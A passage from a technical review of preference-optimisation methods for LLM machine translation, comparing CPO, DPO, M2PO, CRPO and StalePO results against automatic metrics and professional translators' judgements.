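Longer texts are another difficulty. FLORES sentences average 21 words, whereas most segments in the WMT25 test sets were around 100 words or longer. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) includes document-level results for X-ALMA-13B, a successor to ALMA-R. From English into widely spoken languages, X-ALMA scored 80.2 on COMET-22 and 12.0 on BLEU, while TowerInstruct-13B scored 82.3 and 32.3. The two models were tested on different sets of languages, but the difference in BLEU is large enough to suggest that X-ALMA translates whole documents badly. ALMA-R may well have the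 same weakness, because its preference training used single sentences.

Small open models can still beat much larger ones on quality-estimation metrics, as ALMA-R did in 2024. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter model MiLMMT-46-12B-v1.0 scores 90.1 on XCOMET when translating from English into Czech, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5 and 86.0 for Gemini 3 Pro.

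Such leads sometimes disappear in human evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic rankings may favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among their candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in those rankings for all but one language pair. When Kocmi and colleagues added the human judgements, it fell well behind the best systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, ranked first overall.

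## Do the translation gains survive a change of candidates or metric?

CPO's gains on neural metrics mostly survive, but its side effects depend heavily on where the translations in the training pairs came from. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues showed this in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, the closest re-examination of CPO so far. They kept Xu and colleagues' base model (ALMA-13B), training code and FLORES source sentences, but varied the candidate translations and the metric used to choose each pair from them. In each setup, they compared CPO with plain fine-tuning on the preferred translations.

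### Neural scores rise while word overlap falls

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues labelled the pairs with one metric at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues had averaged two neural metrics. The metrics were XCOMET, CometKiwi (the version that Xu and colleagues call KIWI-XXL) and the lexical metric chrF. The table gives average scores for translation out of English on WMT'22.

| Metric that chose the pairs | Training | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
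|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None (ALMA-13B) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| XCOMET | Fine-tuning | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| XCOMET | CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CometKiwi | Fine-tuning | 92.44 | 81.93 | 50.49 |
| CometKiwi | CPO | 92.19 | 83.64 | 48.11 |
| chrF | Fine-tuning | 92.20 | 81.70 | 50.30 |
| chrF | CPO | 88.89 | 80.99 | 42.50 |

With pairs chosen by XCOMET, CPO raised CometKiwi by 2.4 points but lowered chrF by 1.8. Fine-tuning on the same preferred translations raised all three metrics, though by less. On WMT'23, CPO again raised CometKiwi, from 73.1 to 76.8, and lowered chrF, from 47.3 to 44.3. But for translation into English, CPO raised chrF along with the neural metrics.

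The gains also carried over from the metric used to choose the pairs to the other neural metric, as Xu and colleagues had found, but less reliably than the averages in their paper suggest. When the pairs were chosen with CometKiwi, CPO raised XCOMET scores less than fine-tuning did, and the scores fell for Czech and Icelandic.

A drop in chrF may only mean that the model now words things differently. MetricX, a neural metric from Google, helps check this because it compares the output with a human reference translation without counting matching characters. It measures errors, so lower is better. The score fell from 1.83 to 1.64 with CPO, compared with 1.77 for fine-tuning. This supports the explanation that only the wording changed, provided MetricX is reliable on outputs of this kind.

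The last row of the table is harder to discount. When pairs are ranked by chrF, the human reference is always the preferred translation, since it matches itself perfectly. Yet training with CPO on these pairs made the model's translations less like the references, lowering chrF by 7 points out of English and by 13 into English.

### What happens when human translations always win

To find the cause, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues scored the candidates with XCOMET again and left out one source of translations at a time. Without the human translations, chrF after CPO was 50.67, higher than before training, but CometKiwi rose only to 81.97, a third of the original gain. Leaving out GPT-4's translations instead made chrF slightly worse.

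They then took every preferred translation from the same writer. They kept a pair only if that translation scored higher on XCOMET than at least one other candidate, so every label was correct by XCOMET's scores. The table again covers translation out of English, where the untrained model scores 91.91 on XCOMET and 49.49 on chrF.

| Always preferred | XCOMET, fine-tuning | XCOMET, CPO | chrF, fine-tuning | chrF, CPO |
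|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B | 91.94 | 91.75 | 49.35 | 48.56 |
| GPT-4 | 91.96 | 90.50 | 50.73 | 50.22 |
| Human text | 92.35 | 86.97 | 50.12 | 39.81 |

CPO did worse than fine-tuning in all three cases. When the human text was always preferred, it ended five points below the untrained model on XCOMET, the metric used to label the pairs. The drop came from three languages, with XCOMET falling from 89 to 76 for Icelandic, from 91 to 79 for Czech and from 89 to 84 for Chinese. It rose slightly for German and Russian, although BLEU for German fell from 27.7 to 18.5.

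Differences in style probably explain this. If every preferred translation comes from a person and every rejected one from a machine, the most consistent difference between the two sides is the writer. People reorder clauses and choose less predictable words, while machines tend to stay close to the source. The preference loss falls as the preferred side becomes more probable relative to the rejected side, whatever distinguishes them. ALMA already gives machine-like wording a high probability, so the easiest way to separate the sides is to lower that probability, even for wording that was good. Human wording varies from one sentence to the next and is harder to learn, so some of the probability goes instead to phrasing that neither writer would have used. Fine-tuning doesn't train against any translation, which would explain why the same human translations did no harm when used that way.

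The usual three-writer data has a milder form of the same problem. The human text scores 100 on chrF by definition, and the two machwine translations average about 60. Since the preferred translations average 76 and the rejected ones 78, the human text must be preferred in roughly two fifths of pairs and rejected in nearly half. So most pairs contain one human and one machine translation. The pairs that prefer the human text and those that reject it push in opposite directions and partly cancel. Out of English, the human text scores better and should be preferred more often, which is consistent with chrF falling only in that direction.

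Dropping the reference model may make the collapse worse. Suppose ALMA gives its own translation, the rejected one, a log-probability of −15 and the preferred human one −40. The policy margin is −25, so with $\beta=0.1$ CPO gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(2.5)\approx0.92$, whereas DPO starts every pair at 0.5. CPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs whose preferred translation is least likely under the model relative to the rejected one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not run DPO, so nobody has checked whether a reference model would have prevented the collapse.

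The collapse also suggests that the training code averages the NLL term over tokens instead of summing it. A summed term would far outweigh the preference term, so CPO should have ended up close to fine-tuning, but their results were far apart.

### Pairs from the model's own samples

If mixing writers causes the problem, pairs from a single writer should avoid it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each source sentence from ALMA-13B, scored them with XCOMET, and picked one that scored above the model's ordinary output and one that scored below it. To make the comparison fair, they first matched the average quality of the three-writer pairs, which was about 88 on XCOMET for rejected translations and about 97 for preferred ones. All rows below the first use CPO.

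| Candidates | XCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 |
| ALMA, GPT-4 and human text | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 |
| ALMA and GPT-4 | 92.44 | 81.97 | 1.78 | 50.67 |
| ALMA's samples, matched quality | 92.69 | 82.91 | 1.69 | 49.02 |
| ALMA's samples, best setting | 92.87 | 83.47 | 1.66 | 49.11 |

Training on ALMA's own samples gave nearly all of the gain on neural metrics and removed most of the chrF loss, without GPT-4 or a human translator. This is the paper's most useful result, because many languages have no strong outside system to learn from. For translation into English, training on the outside candidates still scored slightly higher on XCOMET (89.95 against 89.58), perhaps because ALMA can learn more from GPT-4 in that direction.

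The best setting came from a grid of nine datasets that combined three quality levels for the preferred translation with three for the rejected one. The preferred translation should be as good as possible, at around 105% of the base model's quality, and the rejected one moderately worse, at around 90%. If the base model's ordinary output scores 93 on XCOMET, those levels are 98 and 85. The model learns little from a rejected translation that is nearly as good as the preferred one, while a terrible one is a mistake it would rarely make anyway, like the jumbled sentences in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

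The exact level of the rejected translations isn't critical. Lowering them to 75 gave an average XCOMET of 90.9 over all ten directions, compared with about 91.2 for the best setting. The researchers chose the best setting by its WMT'22 test scores, which biases those scores in its favour, but it also beat the matched-quality version on WMT'23 when translating out of English (88.5 against 87.9).

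All 50 samples came from ALMA-13B before training, and training made one pass through them. The result therefore supports using data close to the policy, but it does not test online training. The run had about 160 updates, so the policy may not have changed enough for fresh samples to add much.

*CroCo* reports a similar benefit from self-generated data in general multilingual tuning. DPO on its own outputs improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. When the pairs came from a different model, aya-3B, scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes this to the data's source rather than its quality, arguing that the effect appears whichever model supplies the outside data. In this test, though, the outside model was only about a third the size of the model being trained, so lower data quality may have contributed.

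### Choosing pairs by the model's own confidence

With dozens of samples per sentence, there are many possible pairs, and a metric alone may not pick the most instructive one. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, also consider how likely the model is to write each translation. They take the best-scoring sample as the preferred output $y_w$ and look for the rejected output $y_l$ that maximises

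$$\mathrm{CR}^+=K\,\big[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big]+\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the average of two quality-estimation scores between 0 and 1, and $K=50$ puts the two brackets on a similar scale. The second bracket is the negative of the reference margin, so it is large when the starting model favours the worse translation.

In an invented example, the best sample has a quality score of 0.95 and a log-probability of −18. The first rival scores 0.65 with a log-probability of −40, so the quality gap contributes 15 and the confidence term −22, for a total of −7. The second scores 0.85 with a log-probability of −12, which gives 5 for quality and 6 for confidence, for a total of 11. CRPO rejects the second rival because its total is higher, and this is a smaller mistake that the model is likely to make, whereas a rule based on quality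 alone would reject the first, which the model would hardly ever write.

Cui and colleagues drew 64 samples per sentence from ALMA-7B and tested several selection rules. They used KIWI-XL, but not COMET-22, in choosing the pairs. The table gives averages over ten translation directions, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Training pairs | KIWI-XL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-7B) | 73.1 | 85.6 |
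| Xu and colleagues' three-writer pairs | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| Best and worst sample by quality | 73.9 | 85.9 |
| Best quality gap plus confidence (CRPO) | 74.6 | 86.2 |

CRPO also scored highest of the methods tested on BLEURT, which is not a COMET metric, with 75.0 against 74.4 for the three-writer pairs. The differences are small, and the paper reports neither chrF nor human ratings, but they agree with the earlier results that the model's own samples can replace outside candidates and that the rejected output should be a plausible mistake. Outside translations can still help in small amounts. Most metrics rose slightly when Cui and colleagues added the three-writer translations to the pool and used a variant of their score to choose from it.

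The choice of training pairs affected scores far more than whether training used a reference model. CRPO deliberately selects pairs on which the reference margin is negative. Yuan and colleagues call such pairs "pessimistic" and argue that DPO handles them badly, which would give CPO an advantage. But when Cui and colleagues trained on the same pairs with CPO instead of DPO plus an NLL term, no average score changed by more than about 0.1 points, and DPO was marginally ahead. On the three-writer pairs, CPO was ahead by less than 0.2 points.

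Simple rules can label some preference pairs without a metric. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) wanted a Slovene model, GaMS-9B, to translate whole English articles reliably. They translated Wikipedia and news articles with GaMS and EuroLLM-9B. If one output was in Slovene and the other was in the wrong language or cut short, they preferred the first. They also made rejected outputs by adding unwanted openings such as "Slovene translation:" to good ones. They used CometKiwi to label the remaining 55% of pairs, and only where the two scores differed by more than 0.05, so that noise in the metric would not determine the label.

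After DPO on about 35,000 such pairs, the share of Wikipedia articles in the wrong language or cut short fell from 13% to 0.8%. On articles without those faults, CometKiwi rose from 69.8 to 73.5. On a public benchmark of single sentences, chrF rose only from 59.3 to 59.7, and EuroLLM stayed ahead at 60.6. Most of the benefit probably came from removing gross failures on long texts, which people can verify without relying on a quality metric.

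### Old human corrections and StalePO's anchor

Translation companies often hold large stores of post-edits, which are human corrections of machine translations. Many of them correct the output of a system that the company has since replaced. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tried to use such data at Amazon to train GPT-OSS 120B, a much stronger model than the one people had corrected. They treated the post-edit as the preferred output and the old system's translation as the rejected one. The new model often writes something better than either, but the post-edits still contain useful corrections, for instance towards the conversational Hindi that the company's style guide requires.

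Imitating the post-edits would then lower quality in other respects. StalePO's preference loss instead tends to push both outputs down, the old translation more than the post-edit. That leaves open where the lost probability goes, so the method adds an anchor. Before training, the researchers sample the model's own translation $y_b$ of each source, and the loss includes the penalty

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

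If the frozen model gives $y_b$ a log-probability of −20 and the policy gives it −23, the penalty is 3. If the policy gives it −18, the penalty is zero. The anchor thus penalises the policy only when the model's earlier output becomes less likely. A further term keeps the policy's next-token probabilities close to the frozen model's at every position.

The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven of an AI judge's checks for qualities such as accuracy, terminology and style. The table shows the percentage-point change in this share for English-to-Hindi translation.

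| Training | Change in segments passing all checks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with anchor | −0.2 |
| DPO with token-level term | +0.5 |
| Downward push | +0.6 |
| Downward push with anchor | +7.4 |
| Downward push with anchor and token-level term (StalePO) | +14.9 |

Professional translators confirmed the full method's gain, at 13.8 points on 2,000 segments, but also found slightly more accuracy errors. For Turkish, the AI judge measured a gain of 4.6 points.

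These ablations show only that a loss which pushes both outputs down needs an anchor, not that stale data in general need one. Adding the anchor to DPO achieved nothing, and Dhaipule and colleagues did not run CPO or any other preference loss without a reference model. They treat fine-tuning as a stand-in for CPO, which is doubtful because Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning and a preference term did much better together than apart. The design also depends on the frozen model. A trainer could store that model's log-probability for $y_b$ as one number, but the token-level term needs the model's full set of next-token probabilities at every position.

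A project at SAP successfully trained on old post-edits with neither an anchor nor a reference model. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, used English-German corrections from several systems over several years to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the right term where the company's dictionary allows several. "Transfer", for example, has 27 possible German translations. They removed the reference model because the starting model made the mistakes they wanted to correct, but they kept a fine-tuning term in the loss. The share of correct terms rose from 53.7% to 56.3% with no significant drop in COMET. Most of that gain came from extra fine-tuning on the terms, which reached 55.8% without any preference loss.

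The age of the data therefore matters less than whether the preferred outputs are better than what the model already writes. At SAP the preferred outputs were better, so imitation was safe. Dhaipule and colleagues themselves recommend imitation in that case.

The StalePO results also complicate the argument about chrF. StalePO lowered chrF from 55.6 to 52.2 and also lowered COMET, yet translators judged the output much improved. Fine-tuning raised BLEU by 8 points but barely improved the translations. The reference translations were post-edits of the old system's output, so a model lost points for following the new style guide. Overlap with reference translations can therefore fall while quality improves, at least when those references are a poor model of what users want.

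### Do the metrics agree with professional translators?

Nearly all of these pairs rely on automatic metrics, so their value depends on whether the metrics' rankings match a good translator's. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) had one professional linguist per language pair score five systems' translations of 200 English-German and 200 Chinese-English sources. The combination of XCOMET and CometKiwi that Xu and colleagues used agreed only weakly with the linguists' scores, with rank correlations of 0.27 for English-German and 0.38 for Chinese-English.

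Its top choice was among the linguist's favourites 45.5% and 46.6% of the time. A random choice would have been among them about 26% of the time for German and a little under 40% for Chinese-English, where the linguist often gave several translations the same top score. Averaging two sizes of XCOMET did slightly better, at 47.0% and 48.7%. Choosing the best translation was hard because all five systems were strong. Preference pairs usually contrast the best candidate with the worst, which is easier.

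*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) directly checks such pairs for English into Spanish. Annotators scored both translations in 200 metric-labelled pairs without knowing which one the metric preferred. They favoured the metric's choice in 112 pairs and the rejected translation in 66, with 22 ties. So metric labels are informative, but the annotators disagreed with more than a third of them when ties are excluded.

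The linguists also scored ALMA-13B-R, the model that CPO produced. It came last of the five for Chinese-English, with 66.0 out of 100 against 79.1 for GPT-4, and fourth for German, where the differences were not significant. On WMT'23, averaged over three directions out of English, it had the best MetricX score of any system, ahead of GPT-4 and Google Translate, but the lowest chrF. These results suggest that neural metrics overrate ALMA-13B-R compared with other systems, though they don't contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that people preferred it to the original ALMA.

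The improvement in MetricX after CPO is weaker evidence of quality than it first appears, even though MetricX played no part in training ALMA-13B-R. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied systems that use a metric to filter training data or to choose among candidate translations. They found that scores for individual translations became strongly distorted, even on related metrics that the systems had not optimised.

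Agrawal and colleagues then built their own dataset, MT-Pref, from recent texts in 18 translation directions. Its candidates come from six machine translation systems, with no human translations, and they used both sizes of XCOMET to choose the best and worst. They then used CPO to train TowerInstruct-7B on either MT-Pref or Xu and colleagues' data. For translation out of English, both datasets raised COMET from 84.3 to about 85. MT-Pref also raised chrF, from 52.3 to 53.0. Xu and colleagues' data made the translations noticeably longer and lowered chrF to 49.9, so COMET can rise while chrF falls in a model other than ALMA.

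Agrawal and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 is the cause. It wrote 45% of the preferred translations in the older data and may have passed on its wordier style. Experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that the human translations are the cause instead. On ALMA, chrF stayed low when they removed GPT-4's translations and recovered when they removed the human ones. When they always preferred GPT-4's translation, chrF ended slightly above its starting value. GPT-4 may still explain the extra length.

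## Does the choice of loss matter more than the quality of the feedback?

In translation, the quality of the feedback seems to matter somewhat more than the choice of loss, as long as the loss is reasonable. The best evidence comes from M2PO (multi-perspective multi-pair preference optimisation). Wang and colleagues trained one translation model with five losses, first on pairs that a quality-estimation metric had labelled in the usual way and then on pairs built with better feedback. On the usual pairs, four of the five losses scored within 0.4 XCOMET points of each other. M2PO raised the score for each loss by between half a point and one point, but it changes more than the feedback, so only part of that gain comes from better labels.

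### Fluent translations that leave something out

Quality-estimation metrics work well on clear failures and near-perfect translations, but are less reliable on fluent translations that omit or invent part of the content. Wang and colleagues tested this on HalOmi, a benchmark in which people labelled translations for hallucinations (content with no basis in the source) and omissions. They scored the translations with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash what percentage of the source's content each translation covered. Both metrics tracked coverage well when it was below 30% or above 80%, but between those levels they often gave high scores to flawed translations.

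The table shows how well each score correlated with the human labels, multiplied by 100, with and without the partial errors.

| | Hallucinations, all | Without partial ones | Omissions, all | Without partial ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | 61.4 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 65.9 |
| XCOMET | 69.7 | 72.6 | 62.4 | 73.1 |
| Coverage score (Gemini) | 76.7 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 79.7 |

Wang and colleagues call this a systematic blind spot, which is a little strong. Partial omissions also lowered the coverage score's correlation by 8 points, so they are hard for any judge. The metrics do penalise omissions on average: XCOMET gave 79.5 to translations without omissions, 52.9 to those with partial ones and 16.1 to those with full ones. But scores for individual sentences are unreliable, and preference pairs depend on those scores.

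One of their examples is a German notice asking people to recycle only containers that are completely empty. The base model, GemmaX2-28-9B, translated it as "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", without the "only". GPT-4o-mini wrote "Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling". KIWI-XXL gave the first version 69.4 and the second 45.5, and MetricX also rated the first higher in quality. A preference pair made from these two translations would teach the policy to drop the "only". However, "contribute" is an odd verb here, which may justify some of the difference, and XCOMET ranked the second version slightly higher.

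KIWI-XXL's scores are harder to defend in another case. It gave 80.1 to a Chinese sentence that broke off halfway through a verb and continued with the English word "evacuated", but only 73.9 to a complete translation by GPT-4o-mini.

### How M2PO builds its pairs

M2PO corrects the metric with a second opinion and then uses more of the candidates:

1. Sample eight translations of each source sentence, four from the base model and four from GPT-4o-mini.
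2. Score each one with KIWI-XXL and have GPT-4o-mini grade its faithfulness. Multiply the score by 1 for a full match, 0.7 for minor errors or omissions, 0.3 if the core meaning is lost and 0.1 if the translation is unrelated to the source.
3. Combine the result with the policy's own confidence, meaning its average log-probability per token.
4. Rank the eight translations and pair the best with the worst, the second-best with the second-worst, and so on.
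5. Train on all four pairs with CPO's loss, and add a ranking loss over the whole list.

Multiplying the metric score by the grade works well for the "evacuated" sentence. GPT-4o-mini graded it 0.3, so its score falls from 80.1 to 24.0, far below the complete translation. The method works less well on the recycling notice, which Wang and colleagues present as a case where the grade overrides the metric's bias. The version without "only" falls from 69.4 to 48.6 but still ranks above the other, which stays at 45.5. GPT-4o-mini also gave its own translation full marks, although that version leaves out "completely".

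For the third step, let $\hat r_s$ be the corrected score and $\hat r_d$ the confidence, each standardised over the eight candidates. The combined reward is

$$r=\sigma\big((1-\alpha)\,\hat r_s+\alpha\,\hat r_d\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ on the policy's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training. The candidates never change, so training is offline, but their ranking shifts as the policy does. The ranking uses the policy's confidence because, on HalOmi, the base model's confidence rose steadily with coverage, even in the middle range where the metrics were less reliable. Still, with a weight of 0.9, the ranking late in training mostly favours what the policy already finds likely. Ranking by confidence alone gave an XCOMET score of 88.3, compared with 89.4 for ignoring confidence and 89.7 for the rising weight.

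Each pair's share of the CPO loss is proportional to the gap between its two rewards. Suppose eight translations have rewards of 0.88, 0.80, 0.71, 0.55, 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.12 (invented numbers), and the best is paired with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. The gaps are then 0.76, 0.58, 0.38 and 0.10, which gives the pairs weights of 0.42, 0.32, 0.21 and 0.05, so the two middling translations have little effect on the loss.

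The ranking loss compares two distributions over the eight candidates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{8}P_r(y_k\mid x)\,\log P_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the policy's probabilities rescaled to add up to one over the list, and $P_r$ is proportional to $e^{r}$. All the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the target never makes the best translation more than 2.7 times as probable as the worst. In the example, the ratio is 2.1. The log-probabilities of two real translations can easily differ by 10, which is a factor of about 22,000. As written, the ranking loss therefore mostly restrains the preference term by keeping the candidates' probabilities from drifting far apart. It may provide some of the stability that a reference model provides in DPO. Removing the ranking loss lowered the XCOMET score by about half a point.

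### Five losses on the same data

In the comparison of losses, each standard pair consists of the candidates with the highest and lowest scores from KIWI-XXL alone. The training set had about 20,000 source sentences for translation between English and each of Chinese, German and Japanese, and the test set was WMT'23. One of the losses, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), raises or lowers the probability of each output separately instead of comparing two, and keeps a reference model.

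| Loss | Reference model | Coverage, standard pairs | XCOMET, standard pairs | Coverage, with M2PO | XCOMET, with M2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 96.09 | 87.16 | | |
| DPO | Yes | 96.91 | 88.48 | 97.54 | 89.15 |
| KTO | Yes | 96.71 | 88.39 | 97.37 | 89.43 |
| SimPO | No | 97.06 | 88.74 | 97.73 | 89.55 |
| CPO | No | 97.13 | 88.59 | 97.87 | 89.67 |
| ORPO | No | 96.47 | 87.86 | 96.85 | 88.41 |

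On the standard pairs, CPO leads DPO by 0.11 points on XCOMET. By the estimates of metric reliability used for ALMA, a gap that small predicts human judgement only slightly better than chance. Two of the paper's tables also report different XCOMET scores, 89.24 and 89.44, for M2PO with the confidence weight fixed at zero. That 0.20-point discrepancy is a rough measure of the noise in the results, and the differences between DPO, SimPO and CPO are about the same size.

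With M2PO's pairs, CPO's lead over DPO grows to 0.52 points. That could be a real difference, but CPO also has an NLL term and DPO doesn't, so we can't infer much from it about the effect of the reference model. The other results are mixed. SimPO and ORPO both lack a reference model, but SimPO did slightly better than DPO while ORPO came last both times.

Agrawal and colleagues' test on their MT-Pref dataset is cleaner because they also trained DPO with the NLL term. The table shows TowerInstruct-7B's results on WMT'23.

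| Training | XCOMET, out of English | chrF, out of English | XCOMET, into English | chrF, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.32 | 52.25 | 88.77 | 58.87 |
| DPO | 86.14 | 49.90 | 89.73 | 58.34 |
| DPO with NLL term | 86.37 | 52.42 | 89.60 | 59.43 |
| CPO | 86.43 | 52.95 | 89.70 | 59.62 |

When both losses included the NLL term, removing the reference model changed XCOMET by at most 0.1 points, and a significance test on COMET put the two methods in the same group. Together with the M2PO results, this supports the claim that a translation model can be trained without the reference model. These results are not evidence that removing it improves translations, and the one-point gain seen for ALMA when translating out of English has not reappeared.

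The choice of loss can still matter. Even with M2PO's feedback and pairing, ORPO scored 88.41, just below DPO on the standard pairs, so choosing ORPO would have cancelled the benefit of the better pairs.

### How much of the gain comes from the feedback?

M2PO replaces one pair per sentence with four and adds a ranking loss, so its gain over the standard pairs does not come from feedback alone. In an ablation, training CPO with the new feedback but only one pair per sentence raised XCOMET from 88.59 to 89.16, while the full method reached 89.67. Better feedback therefore accounts for 0.57 points, about half of the gain. This is more than the 0.35 points separating the best and worst of the four leading losses, but less than the gap between SimPO and ORPO.

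Using more candidates doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues also adapted LiPO and Set-MPO, two general methods that learn from whole lists or sets of outputs. Both scored about 88.0 on XCOMET, below ordinary CPO, which uses a single pair.

The faithfulness grade matters most for coverage. Without it, M2PO's coverage score was 96.99, slightly worse than ordinary CPO's, even though its XCOMET score was higher. Most of the partial errors are in translations with coverage between 30% and 80%. These made up 6.2% of test translations after fine-tuning, 6.1% after CPO and 3.0% after M2PO. So CPO on metric labels hardly reduced these errors, which makes sense if the metric used to choose the pairs couldn't reliably detect them.

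A better metric can partly replace the faithfulness grade. When MetricX-24-XXL replaced KIWI-XXL, M2PO reached a coverage of 97.35 without the grade and 97.72 with it. The exact penalties mattered less. Discarding the score of every translation with an error, however small, left coverage almost unchanged but lowered XCOMET by 0.65 points, probably because this treats a slightly flawed translation like a useless one.

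Good pairs also reduced the amount of data needed. With about 5,000 source sentences, a quarter of the training set, M2PO gained 1.86 points on XCOMET, more than the 1.43 points CPO gained from all 20,000. M2PO also worked on a smaller general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where CPO raised XCOMET from 85.2 to 86.6 and M2PO raised it to 87.1.

### Why DPO did not fail this time

Plain DPO slightly lowered ALMA's scores but raised GemmaX2's XCOMET score by 1.3 points. The experiments differ in several ways besides the base model.

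| | ALMA | GemmaX2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the candidates | ALMA, GPT-4 and people | GemmaX2 and GPT-4o-mini |
| Candidates per sentence | 3 | 8 |
| Pairs with nearly equal scores | Kept | Removed if under 2 points apart |
| Training updates | About 170 | About 1,250 |
| Trained adapter | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |

The human translations are the most likely cause. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that mixing human and machine translations can make ALMA worse under CPO, and DPO makes the same comparison without an NLL term to limit the effect. MT-Pref has no human translations either, and plain DPO raised XCOMET there too. GemmaX2's pairs were probably also clearer, because they were chosen from eight candidates with a minimum gap, and DPO had seven times as many updates to learn from them. But nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so the explanation remains a guess.

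DPO may also have had a side effect that the GemmaX2 comparison could not detect. On TowerInstruct, it raised XCOMET but lowered chrF by 2.4 points for translation out of English. Agrawal and colleagues traced this to a fall in the log-probabilities of both translations in each pair. The NLL term prevented the drop. Wang and colleagues compared their losses only on XCOMET and coverage, so they would have missed a similar change in wording.

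### Human ratings and a version without GPT-4o-mini

Experts rated translations of 450 English segments, 150 each into Chinese, German and Japanese, without knowing which system had produced them. The sample was chosen to include many cases where partial errors were likely.

| | Quality (0 to 5) | Fully faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GemmaX2-28-9B | 3.53 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.33 | 87.1% |
| GemmaX2-28-9B with M2PO | 4.37 | 89.1% |

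M2PO clearly improved the base model. Raters found 401 of its 450 translations fully faithful, compared with 327 before training. The gain was largest for Japanese, where quality rose from 3.04 to 4.67, and would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample with fewer difficult cases. M2PO led GPT-4o-mini by nine translations, too few to count as a difference.

The raters did not see translations from CPO or DPO, so their evaluation confirms only that M2PO works as a whole. The claim that its feedback and pairing beat ordinary CPO still depends on automatic scores.

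GPT-4o-mini wrote half of the candidates and graded all of them, so M2PO might mainly be a way of copying a stronger model. To test this, Wang and colleagues built an open-source version in which GemmaX2 wrote all the candidates and Gemma-3-27B graded them. CPO's XCOMET score fell from 88.59 to 88.42 and M2PO's from 89.67 to 89.16, so most of the benefit remains without GPT-4o-mini. The small drop for CPO also fits the earlier finding on ALMA that a model's own samples can nearly replace outside translations.

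### Offline pairs against reinforcement learning

The same task allows a comparison with two online reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and GSPO. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) is a variant of GRPO that uses the probability of a whole output instead of the probabilities of individual tokens. Both methods sampled eight translations at a time.

| Method | Reward | Coverage | XCOMET | Relative training time |
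|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | KIWI-XXL | 97.14 | 89.01 | 8 |
| GSPO | KIWI-XXL | 97.35 | 88.94 | 8 |
| GRPO | M2PO's reward | 97.55 | 89.15 | 8 |
| GSPO | M2PO's reward | 97.76 | 89.28 | 8 |
| M2PO | M2PO's reward | 97.87 | 89.67 | 1 |

M2PO matched or slightly beat GRPO and GSPO in an eighth of the training time. Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns more from direct contrasts between good and flawed translations than from comparing each sample with the group's average. That may be true, but M2PO also learned from GPT-4o-mini's translations, while GRPO and GSPO learned only from the policy's own. The open-source version of M2PO, which didn't use GPT-4o-mini's translations, scored 89.16 on XCOMET, level with GRPO, and 97.37 on coverage, behind both online methods. It also used a different grader, so this comparison isn't exact either, but the offline method's apparent lead could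 well come from GPT-4o-mini.

The shared reward may suit online training less well than it suits M2PO. It includes the policy's confidence, which M2PO uses to rank a fixed list. In reinforcement learning, the same term rewards the policy for outputs to which it already assigns high probability, and that could make its samples less varied. With KIWI-XXL as the only reward, GRPO and GSPO scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on XCOMET than DPO, KTO, SimPO and CPO did when trained on the standard pairs, so online sampling may still have helped.

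The time saving is easier to believe, because GRPO and GSPO generate and score new translations throughout training, while M2PO does that work beforehand. Producing its 160,000 candidates took about $13 in API fees for GPT-4o-mini's translations and grades, plus the time GemmaX2 needed to generate its share. The same dataset can be reused for several training runs.

### When the scores rise and the translations don't

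The longer a model is trained against a metric, the more harm the metric's faults can do. In *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate English speech while the speaker is still talking, using a form of GRPO that rewards a good MetricX score and a short delay. At a delay of about 1.5 seconds, XCOMET rose by up to 7 points and BLEURT by up to 4, and MetricX also improved.

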